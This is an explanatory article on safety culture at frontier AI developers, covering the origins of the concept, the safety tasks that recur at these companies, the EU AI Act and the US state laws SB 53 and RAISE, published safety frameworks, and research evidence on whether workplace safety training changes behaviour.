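# Safety culture at AI developers: how mandates and incentives shape safety work

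## What is safety culture, and what counts as safety work at an AI developer?

Safety culture is the shared habits, priorities and beliefs that determine how an organisation treats danger in its daily work. The term comes from the nuclear industry and has since spread to aviation, oil refining and medicine. More recently, researchers have applied it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. At these companies, safety culture shows in small decisions, such as whether an engineer reports an odd test result the day before a launch and whether a manager who hears about it delays the launch.

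### Where the term comes from

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the reactor explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant earlier that year. People in the industry adopted the phrase without agreeing on what it meant, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). The definition describes safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that ensure, as an overriding priority, that "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance".

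The group gave managers and staff separate duties. Managers provide a framework, which includes a written safety policy, clear lines of authority, rewards and sanctions, and enough experienced people to do the work without undue haste. Staff must respond to it thoughtfully, because good practices are not enough when people follow them mechanically. The group expected all its readers to insist that they already did this, so it added a long set of questions for organisations to examine themselves.

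Under this definition, someone still has to judge how significant a given issue is, which is the hardest part. Constance Perin, who had studied four nuclear plants, called this judgement the crux of the matter. *Taming Prometheus*, a review of writing on safety culture by the sociologist Silbey (2009), quotes her remark.

Dov Zohar introduced the slightly older idea of safety climate in 1980, after studying attitudes to safety in Israeli factories. *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Performance in Intensive Care Units* quotes his definition of it as a summary of the "molar" (overall) perceptions that employees share about their workplace. Ellis, Falkland and colleagues (2023), in *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare*, describe the usual distinction: culture means lasting practices, beliefs and values, while climate means how staff see their organisation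 at a particular time. Staff surveys can therefore measure climate more easily than culture. The two can differ. For example, all the engineers at a company might agree in a survey that "safety comes first here" even though nobody there has ever delayed a launch.

Ellis and colleagues count more than 51 definitions of safety culture, and many researchers use "safety culture" and "safety climate" interchangeably. Li, Goerlandt and colleagues (2022) explain in *Conceptualizing the Contextual Dynamics of Safety Climate and Safety Culture Research* that scholars also disagree about how the two relate. Some treat climate as one part of culture, and others think of culture as the condition in which a climate forms. For most practical purposes, it is enough to distinguish what people report in surveys from what they habitually do.

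### The work itself

Job titles and team boundaries differ between frontier developers, but six safety tasks recur. Specialists usually lead these tasks, and all six depend on people outside the safety team.

| Task | What it involves | Who usually leads it | What falls to other engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Measuring whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network | Evaluation specialists, sometimes with outside testers | Handing over models early enough to test; passing on surprising results |
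| Red-teaming | Attacking a model on purpose to find ways of making it misbehave | Internal specialists and outside experts | Fixing the weaknesses they find |
| Monitoring | Watching models in use, or at work inside the company, for misuse and misbehaviour | Safety and security teams | Connecting new products and training runs to the monitors; keeping logs complete |
| Securing model weights | Protecting the numbers that training produces, since anyone who copies them can run the model | Security team | Following access rules; reporting suspicious activity |
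| Writing safety reports | Publishing test results and known risks at launch, often in a "system card" | Safety staff | Supplying accurate results and correcting drafts |
| Reviewing launches | Judging whether the safeguards are good enough for release | Senior leaders, with expert advice | Building the safeguards; presenting the evidence honestly |

OpenAI's published frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets out how the company tests for severe risks, what it will do when it finds them, and who decides about launches. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The committee is part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which says the committee's remit covers safety and security practices across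 the whole company. In May 2026, when it published a separate framework to match new legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The staff who carry out such a policy can change faster than the policy. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution. By mid-August 2026 the company had dissolved its Preparedness team and given its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in an international AI incident database.

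Older industries offer two views of that move. The IAEA's advisers wanted every large nuclear organisation to keep an independent internal unit to oversee safety and report to senior management. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI companies could learn from industrial disasters, that highly reliable organisations spread safety duties widely while making it clear who answers for each decision. Breaking up a central team is compatible with good practice if specific people still answer for its work.

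Developers put little in writing about how much safety work falls to ordinary engineers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies, and eight of them got 10% or less on risk culture. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%. It commits to making risk practices part of the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs, and holding regular safety drills. The scores cover only written commitments, which companies may not keep, and leave out any good habits that companies may have but never wrote down.

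### Why attention runs short

For most engineers, the tasks in the table's last column come on top of a main job. Checking a dataset or connecting a product to a monitor takes hours away from work that has a deadline. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies a hazard analysis method to AI products and includes a hypothetical example. A company ships a badly designed safety filter because the analyst responsible had no time to review the dataset and give the product manager safety requirements before launch. The scenario is plausible, and it doesn't require anyone to be careless or ill-intentioned.

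David Robinson described a similar pressure at OpenAI, where he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. After resigning in autumn 2026, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks necessary, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson's account is one departing employee's judgement, though he was well placed to make it.

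The time a company spends on safety testing is, by itself, a poor guide to how much care it takes. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness at the time, said that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". He may have been right, since software can run tests in an afternoon that once took people a week. But automation saves the most time on tests that someone has already thought of, and people still have to notice results that those tests were not designed to find.

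Prevention is also hard to recognize because it succeeds when nothing happens. Kroll and colleagues point out that although an accident proves a failure, a period without accidents does not prove that the precautions worked. Suppose one team spends a week strengthening its monitoring, another spends the week on a new feature, and neither has an incident that quarter. Their manager can see the feature but not the incident that the monitoring may have prevented, and will be tempted to give prevention less time in the next quarter. If this happens repeatedly, it can lead to a capability trap, a spiral in which cutting improvement work to meet targets makes the targets harder to meet.

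### Can a company build a safety culture?

Some researchers who worry about catastrophes from AI think developers can and should build a strong safety culture. In a 2023 overview of AI risks, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues say that in such a culture, staff see safety as a goal of their work rather than a constraint on it, leaders show commitment to safety, and people can discuss risks without fear of retribution. They recommend teachable habits such as questioning whether things are as they seem, thinking like an attacker, and studying near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). They draw on organisations that run nuclear reactors, aircraft carriers and air traffic control with few disasters. They add that these practices will not solve every problem with AI, which even its makers understand poorly.

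David Manheim, another AI safety researcher, argues that other safety measures depend on culture. Audits and standards help people who care about safety, but turn into box-ticking where people do not. He is less hopeful that an AI company could easily build a culture of caring about safety. Workers in many dangerous trades face the hazards themselves, which keeps them alert, while most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on other people. Checklists and drills suit known, present dangers better than unfamiliar ones. AI companies have also taken their norms from academia and start-ups, where few people expect their work to hurt anyone. Manheim still thinks the attempt is worthwhile, with risk analysis, red-teaming and audits serving some of the purposes that routine serves in other industries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a related proposal that outside auditors examine whether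 people at a company actively look for hidden faults before these cause incidents.

Silbey objects to treating culture as a tool at all. She finds that much of the literature reduces it to the attitudes of individuals, often those with the least authority. Her main example is the 2005 accident at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP named worker fatigue as one of the root causes. An independent panel found that workers were fatigued because management had relied on routine overtime to meet production needs instead of hiring more people. Improving workers' attitudes would not have changed that policy.

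Silbey is also sceptical of attempts to make organisations reliable through backup systems, constant training and local decision-making. Some organisations with all these features still have accidents, and supporters of this approach then blame poor management or change their criteria for success. In her view, culture emerges from everyday practice, including conflicts of interest and differences in power, and nobody can engineer its results with confidence.

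Kroll and colleagues apply this objection to AI. "Culture is not an operating system," they write, meaning that a company cannot install one and expect a predictable fall in risk. A culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the junior pilot's decision will stand only if the organisation has already agreed to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. They doubt the value of appointing an official critic for the same reason. In experiments, assigning someone to play devil's advocate had limited effects when the dissent was not genuine or the group saw it as a formality.

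Both sides cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 but interpret it differently. Hendrycks and colleagues see a failure of culture, in which pressure to keep up the pace of launches had displaced concern for safety. Kroll and colleagues stress that a few engineers repeatedly warned about the danger of launching in the cold but lacked the power to stop the launch. If this reading is correct, teaching staff to raise concerns is not enough, because safety also depends on how a developer responds when a concern would delay a launch. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, can recommend safeguards, but the company's leaders may reject them.

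The two sides also disagree about which dangers matter. Kroll and colleagues reject the focus on AI itself as a future catastrophe and want attention on the harms that existing systems cause in use. This dispute is an example of the lack of agreement about risks that Manheim had listed among the obstacles to a safety culture in AI.

The critics still see ways for companies to improve safety. Kroll and colleagues accept that some kinds of team training can substantially improve safety when they help people get past hierarchy and rigid roles. Ellis and colleagues cite evidence from health care that team training, and visits by executives to the places where staff work, have improved patient safety. A company can try such practices and check whether they help without first defining culture. The health care results apply only loosely to AI developers, though, because a hospital can count the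 patients it harms, while a developer may go years without the kind of disaster it most wants to prevent.

A closer precedent is site reliability engineering, a software discipline that Google engineers helped create to keep large internet services running. Its central tool is an "error budget", a limit that leaders set in advance on how much a service may fail. When the service exceeds that limit, new features wait. Executives can often override the rule, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues credit the method's success to this advance commitment, which gives engineers an agreed rule to cite when they want to delay a launch. It also helps that outages are frequent enough to count, that they cost the company money, and that a service can survive a certain number of them. No developer can set a budget of that kind for stolen model weights.

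## What do laws and company policies require of AI developers' staff?

Software companies chose the error budget as a rule for themselves. Frontier developers must now also follow outside rules, and as of December 2026 the main ones come from the European Union and California. New York and Illinois will add theirs at the start of 2027. A company can satisfy some of these rules by publishing a document on its website. Others require it to create a role, file a report, train its staff or achieve a particular result.

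| What the rule demands | Example | Where it comes from, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A document | Publish a frontier safety framework and follow it | California's SB 53, in force; New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 |
| A role | Make an executive who does not run research or products responsible for monitoring risk | EU Code of Practice, voluntary |
| A report | Notify the state of a critical safety incident | SB 53, within 15 days; RAISE Act, within 72 hours |
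| Training | Take measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Article 4 of the EU AI Act, in force |
| An outcome | Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns | EU Code of Practice, voluntary and only as an example |

The binding rules mostly concern documents and reports. The provisions closest to safety culture, such as independent roles and staff who feel able to object, appear mainly in a code that companies can choose not to sign.

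### Training under the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act has required providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them at work, to attend to their staff's "AI literacy". AI literacy means the skills and knowledge people need to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of the opportunities, risks and possible harm.

Lawmakers rewrote the article in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The old version required companies to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. Both versions, shown in the law firm Osborne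 Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), require companies to take account of what their staff already know and of the people on whom they will use the systems.

The old duty was already only a duty to try, because it applied "to their best extent". Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, therefore overstates its strictness in describing the change as a relaxation of a strict obligation. Lawmakers removed the standard for judging the attempt. A regulator could once ask whether an engineer's knowledge was sufficient for the job, but now has firm grounds to ask only whether the company did something to support learning. Lewis Silkin says that in practice companies should document their training and awareness programmes but do not have to certify anyone's competence.

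The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have gone further and replaced the duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. Lawmakers kept a duty in the final text but softened it because, according to the preamble, strict obligations did not suit every type of company and made compliance more burdensome, particularly for smaller ones. This reasoning is stronger for a small firm that uses a chatbot than for a frontier developer, which can easily afford to train its staff.

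Article 4 is also not tailored to the safety work at such a developer. It covers people in any kind of business who deal with "the operation and use of AI systems", and it mentions none of the tasks that matter most at the frontier, such as testing for dangerous abilities or securing model weights. A developer could probably comply by offering a general course on AI that omits these tasks. Even a well-designed course may not change what engineers do.

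The Act also sets more specific training duties, but they fall on deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include those for certain uses in employment, education and law enforcement. The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

### Roles and risk culture in the EU Code of Practice

Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have further obligations under the AI Act. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms that could spread from these models across society. They can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help show that they comply, although following it is not conclusive proof. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments for companies "who choose to rely on the Code". Signing is voluntary, but a developer that declines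 still has to meet the Act's obligations in some other way.

In Commitment 8, which affects a company's organisation the most, signatories promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level. The drafters describe an arrangement that they will presume to be good enough. In this arrangement, a board committee or similar independent body oversees how the company handles risk. The executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research, have to manage it, and they delegate parts of that job to the managers of particular research areas or products. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors their work and must not also run research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the board that the process is adequate.

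The arrangement addresses a conflict of interest in two ways. A head of research who wants to launch a model is also accountable for its dangers, and a colleague with no product to launch monitors how well the head of research manages them. The nuclear industry's advisers recommended an independent internal safety unit for a similar purpose.

Signatories must also give appropriate resources to the people responsible for risk, which the drafters list as staff, money, access to information and computing power. Tests for dangerous abilities run on the same kind of chips that research and product teams want, so a safety team with enough people can still fall behind if it lacks computing power. The Code sets no minimum for any of these resources.

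The third part of the commitment, Measure 8.3, concerns "a healthy risk culture". Samwald and colleagues give seven examples of indicators:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- People can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Staff who assess and reduce risks have incentives and enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased judgements.
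- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports appropriately.
- The company informs workers every year about its whistleblower protection policy.
- The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

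The seven are examples joined by "and/or", so a signatory does not have to satisfy them all. Signatories must promote a healthy risk culture and take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way. Two companies could plausibly claim to meet this duty while doing very different things.

Most of the indicators describe what managers do, such as sending out a policy. The surveys and the use of reporting channels are more informative because they depend on how staff respond, though surveys capture only the safety climate. As worded, the indicator on incentives covers staff who assess and reduce risks. It leaves out the bonuses and promotions of the engineers who build the product, although safety work depends on those engineers too.

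The Code's rules on incidents affect those engineers more directly. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a death within ten. They must also analyse the cause of each incident. The drafters warn that the relevant information is often scattered, and that someone may have overwritten it by the time a company notices a problem. Signatories therefore need to keep records before anything goes wrong, which in practice means engineers across the company must keep complete logs. At least once a year, signatories must check whether they have followed their own framework, and record each departure from it and the reason.

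### Documents, reports and whistleblowers in US state law

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires these large developers to write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company tests for catastrophic risks, how it protects unreleased model weights, and what "internal governance practices" ensure that all this happens. SB 53 does not specify those practices, so developers can decide for themselves how to assign responsibilities, whereas the EU's Code describes a separate executive to monitor risk.

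A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a promise the company once made voluntarily becomes a mandate for its staff. The penalty is small for companies of this size, at most 0.2% of annual revenue per violation, but it may still give lawyers a reason to write "we may consider" instead of "we will" in the next version of the framework.

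SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state summaries, every three months by default, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries can cover work done long before a model is launched, or on models that are never launched.

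SB 53 deals with staff most directly through its whistleblower protections. A developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to a manager. It must tell covered employees about these rights, either by displaying a notice at all times or by sending one each year that they acknowledge. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

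SB 53 defines a covered employee narrowly, as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A specialist who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies, but a product engineer who notices that nobody has connected a training run to the monitoring system may not. That engineer can still report violations of the law under an older Californian statute, but the new protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule applies only to covered employees. The danger must also pose a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

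New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* finds that the frameworks it requires are identical to those required by California's SB 53. But the laws differ in ways that matter for staff. New York provides no whistleblower protections, and it gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they establish that one has occurred or know enough to reasonably believe it has. If an engineer's knowledge counts as the company's, an engineer who waits a week to tell anyone would use up about half the time California allows and miss New York's deadline.

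Large developers must also register with New York, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. The state began preparing for enforcement when its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements and adds independent audits of compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. An auditor can check whether a company's staff follow its published framework, which the framework itself does not show. In New York, a new research centre at Binghamton University will instead help the state review the frameworks companies submit.

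Neither SB 53 nor Commitment 8 of the EU's Code requires a training course. An engineer at a developer that follows both could receive a yearly notice about whistleblowing and an explanation of the company's framework, but never be taught how to recognise a worrying test result.

### What companies promise in their own frameworks

State laws oblige large developers to follow their own frameworks, so developers' obligations depend largely on what they choose to put in them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research group SaferAI, scores twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments earn higher scores than phrases such as "as appropriate".

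Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers meant the standard to be demanding, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Companies could still improve a good deal by copying one another, since a framework that combined the best provision any company had written on each criterion would score 54%. The gap between the median and the combined best was widest in governance, which covers decision-making, audits and culture, at 20% versus 75%.

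Company policies often lack roles that the EU's Code describes in detail. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar position in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, and most also scored low on risk culture. NVIDIA promises safety drills, a form of training that is closer to an engineer's daily work than a general AI literacy course. Few of the other companies are likely to have put anything comparable in writing, given their low scores on culture.

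These scores are based on companies' documents, not their conduct. The study cites xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a published summary of a model's tests and limits) although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The scores also depend on whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company can earn credit for promising an outside audit and then hire an auditor with too little expertise. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write one of the frameworks it graded, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

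The scores of the top two companies are out of date, and the ranking may be too. The researchers graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic released a new version in February 2026. OpenAI, which came second with 33%, has since added its framework for legal requirements and dissolved its Preparedness team.

The researchers found that earlier revisions had sometimes weakened commitments without a clear justification. SB 53 makes this harder to do quietly by requiring large developers to publish and explain any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. But companies may keep more than one framework. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which SaferAI judged less comprehensive than its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI also has two documents. If regulators enforce only the framework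 written for legal compliance, a company could break the more ambitious promises in its other one without penalty.

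## Does mandatory training change what engineers do?

Safety training can change what people know more than their attitudes or behavior, and it has the least effect on the number of accidents. After a course, an engineer may pass a quiz on reporting worrying test results and still be no more likely to report one. Almost all the measured evidence comes from hospitals, offices, farms and financial firms, so how well it applies to AI developers depends on how closely their work resembles the work in those places.

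### From knowledge to accidents

Researchers usually express the effect of a course as a standardised difference, which is the gap between trained and untrained people's average results, divided by how widely results vary from person to person. The average trained person does better than about 84% of untrained people if the value is 1, and better than about 58% if it is 0.2.

*How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* (Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) combined 157 studies from many industries. The average effect roughly halved at each step, from 1.18 on learning to 0.61 on using the training at work and 0.26 on indicators of safety itself. Effects were generally weaker when the training was meant to protect people outside the organisation rather than its own staff, which is discouraging for AI developers because their safety work mostly protects outsiders.

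*The Effects of Industry Risk Level on Safety Training Outcomes*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 100 samples, supports the same conclusion. It found that training had an effect of 0.87 on safety knowledge but only 0.25 on safety participation, which covers voluntary acts such as helping colleagues work safely or raising a concern. Much of what a frontier developer needs from its ordinary engineers is this kind of participation, because no rule can list every odd result worth mentioning.

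Randomised trials give firmer evidence because chance decides who gets the training. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2011) found 22 trials published between 1996 and 2007. Only eight were sound enough to help answer whether training works better than no training.

| Outcome | Sound trials | Median effect | Strength of evidence, as rated by Robson and colleagues |
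|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 2 | 2.52 | Insufficient: too few trials |
| Attitudes and beliefs | 1 | 0.84 | Insufficient: too few trials |
| Behaviour | 6 | 1.09 | Strong |
| Health, including injuries | 5 | -0.04 | Insufficient: small effects in both directions |

"Insufficient" means different things for knowledge and for health. Training had very large effects on knowledge, but only two sound trials had measured them. There were enough trials on health, but on average they showed no effect. The behaviour result is encouraging, although it covers fairly simple habits, such as adjusting an office workstation or taking precautions against blood-borne infection, and half of those trials relied on workers' own reports.

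Two of the trials found an effect size of only 0.06 for injuries. In one, Danish farmers had a half-day safety check of their farm and then a one-day course, where they met farmers who had been injured. In the other, supermarket workers spent 15 minutes practising with box cutters. These results don't prove that the training was useless, because serious injuries are rare enough that a trial with a few hundred people can easily miss a real improvement. Robson and colleagues recommend that workplaces keep training their staff, because it improves how they work, but advise against expecting large gains in health.

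In a larger review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, Dyreborg and colleagues (2022) drew on 100 studies, all of which had counted accidents or used a close substitute, and concluded that training is not effective without other efforts. Changes to equipment prevented more injuries, especially when they worked without anyone having to decide to use them. The equivalent at an AI developer would be software that blocks a training run until someone has connected it to the monitoring system, whereas a course can only remind engineers to connect it.

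### Lectures and practice

The format of training may affect how well it works. In 2006, Michael Burke and colleagues combined 95 studies, covering nearly 21,000 participants, and sorted the courses into three levels of engagement. Lectures, videos and pamphlets were the least engaging, courses with feedback or interactive computer lessons came next, and hands-on practice was the most engaging. The more engaging the training, the more knowledge rose and the more accidents and illnesses fell. *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)*, a later paper on measuring engagement, reports that Burke and colleagues found the most engaging methods about three times as effective as the least engaging.

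Robson and colleagues doubted the comparison because Burke's group had averaged the results for each level separately and then compared the averages. The hands-on courses may therefore have differed from the lectures in other ways, such as who took them or how researchers measured success. Robson's group looked instead for trials that directly compared a more engaging course with a less engaging one. They found only three sound trials that measured behaviour, with a median advantage of just 0.06 for the more engaging course. Each course lasted a single session, and two of the three trials concerned hearing protection, so this is also weak evidence against hands-on practice.

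Burke replied with a further analysis that may explain part of the disagreement. Highly engaging training outperformed less engaging formats when the hazard was severe, but they did about equally well when it was mild. He attributes the difference partly to a "dread factor", since practice can make an ominous danger feel real to the people who face it. This might not work at an AI developer, where, as Manheim pointed out, most of the risks are rare, distant or borne by other people. Rehearsing specific tasks, such as spotting a broken test, would be more promising.

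### A phishing trial at a hospital system

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Companies train staff to resist them. Resisting phishing resembles safety work at an AI developer in that someone busy with another task has to notice that something is wrong. Frontier developers also have to resist phishing, because a stolen password could help an attacker reach their model weights.

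In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare organisation, during 2023. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups, then sent everyone one fake phishing email a month for eight months. Employees in four of the groups who clicked on a link saw one of four kinds of training page, while those in the fifth saw only an error message.

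Training lowered the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points, a statistically significant effect but a small one compared with the differences between emails. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while about 31% fell for one about a change in vacation policy. Training made almost no difference to how many people fell for the vacation message. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

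Employees also had to take a general security course every year, which covered phishing in detail. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked. People who had last taken it more than a year earlier did about as well as people who had finished within the past month. This part of the study was not randomised. It also could not detect a benefit that never wore off, because nearly everyone had presumably taken the course at some point. Such a benefit seems unlikely, though, because people in other studies quickly forgot what they had learned.

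Usage records for the training pages help explain the small effect. Employees, who had other work to do, closed the page within ten seconds in over half of the sessions and completed the training in only 24%. Earlier laboratory studies had found much larger benefits, but their volunteers had come to take part in a study, and in one study they spent 15 minutes on the training.

People who finished an interactive lesson, which made them answer questions about an example email, had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but didn't finish it. Finishing a static page of advice brought no such benefit. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that the interactive lessons taught people something, since careful people would presumably finish both kinds. But finishing an interactive lesson takes more patience than scrolling down a static page and pressing a button, so it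 may be a better sign that someone was careful to begin with.

### Ethics in a licensing exam

The most hopeful evidence about conduct comes from American finance, where people must pass exams before they can work as investment advisers. In 2010, the share of one such exam, the Series 66, that covered rules and ethics fell from 80% to 50%, with technical material making up the rest. In *Can ethics be taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. Those who had passed the version with more on rules and ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct.

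*Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least* (Sutherland, 2020) describes data on nearly 1.2 million financial representatives and advisers between 2007 and 2017. The exam had the most effect on the least experienced and little or none on people who already had misconduct on their records. Walsh, in an MIT Sloan article on the study, adds that the difference also appeared in cases of fraud and theft, which everyone knows to be wrong. The exam therefore seems to have changed what advisers regarded as acceptable, as well as which rules they knew.

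Because the study was not randomised, advisers who qualified before 2010 might have differed from later ones in ways the researchers could not observe. Still, a difference of a quarter in recorded misconduct is impressive for a change in the content of one exam. Part of the reason may be that candidates had to study for the exam, since they needed to pass it to get the job. Few people have to study for a company's annual online course. Since the least experienced advisers responded most, a developer might gain more from training new engineers well than from sending everyone the same refresher each year.

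The exam often had no effect on advisers at firms where misconduct was common. If something similar happens at AI companies, a new engineer who has learned to report odd results will soon stop on a team where nobody else does. However, advisers who had studied more ethics were more likely to leave a firm before a scandal, so a developer that trains its staff well and ignores their concerns may lose those staff.

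### Compulsory and voluntary courses

The exam was compulsory in both versions, so the finance study cannot show whether compulsion helps or harms. The best-known evidence on this comes from diversity training, which companies use to reduce bias in hiring and promotion.

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. After a workplace introduced diversity training, the odds that a manager was a black woman fell by 7% on average, while the odds for white women, black men and white men did not change significantly. Giving someone responsibility for the goal was more effective. Creating a diversity committee, for instance, raised the odds by 19% for white women, 27% for black women and 12% for black men. Training also worked better, at least for white women, in workplaces where a person or group was responsible for progress.

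Kalev and Dobbin, two of the same researchers, then separated compulsory courses from voluntary ones in *Does Diversity Training Increase Corporate Diversity?*, using data on 805 workplaces over the same period. Compulsory training for managers was followed by declines in the shares of black women and Asian-American women in management. Voluntary training was followed by gains for black men, Hispanic men, and Asian-American men and women. Harvard Business Review's *Why Diversity Programs Fail* (2016) reports that five years after companies made the training compulsory, the share of black women among managers had fallen by an average of 9%. This was a relative fall from a low base, since black women held less than 2% of management jobs in the average workplace.

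Kalev and Dobbin explain the difference with two lines of research. Psychologists who study self-determination find that people adopt a goal as their own when they feel they have chosen it, and often rebel when they feel pushed. Sociologists have found that workers resist controls that threaten their independence. In a classic case from the 1950s, a gypsum board company introduced rules against absenteeism, and absenteeism soared. A manager who volunteers for a course may come to see himself as caring about the subject, while one required to attend may conclude that the company is only protecting itself from lawsuits.

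The reason a company gives for the training also seems to matter. Compulsory courses about working with people from other cultures were followed by gains for several groups, whereas those that covered the law were followed only by declines for under-represented groups. The harm from compulsory courses also disappeared at companies with federal contracts, where managers could see diversity as a way to keep an important client. Kalev and Dobbin (2024) describe the usual approach, in which the compliance department runs the sessions, requires attendance, dwells on the risk of litigation and tests people on the law. A company that built a safety course around fines under California's SB 53 would give engineers much the same reason for the training.

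There are good reasons not to apply these findings directly to engineering. Companies were not randomly assigned to compulsory or voluntary training, and those that chose voluntary courses may have been more committed from the start. Kalev and Dobbin controlled for many differences between workplaces, but only about a fifth of the manager courses were voluntary, so the results for voluntary training are based on a few dozen workplaces. They also measured who became a manager, which depends on many decisions besides those of the people in the course.

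The subject of the training also matters. Diversity training can make people feel accused of prejudice, and trainers report that participants often respond with anger. An engineer who has to learn how to protect model weights may be bored, but has much less reason to feel accused. The Campbell Institute's *A Foundation for Evaluating Safety Training Effectiveness* (2023) warns that compulsory safety training may reduce workers' sense of choice, so some of the problem probably carries over. But if the training is voluntary, the engineers who most need it may not come. A developer could avoid much of both drawbacks by making attendance compulsory and letting each team choose which of its own problems to practise on.

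### Why lessons fail to reach the work

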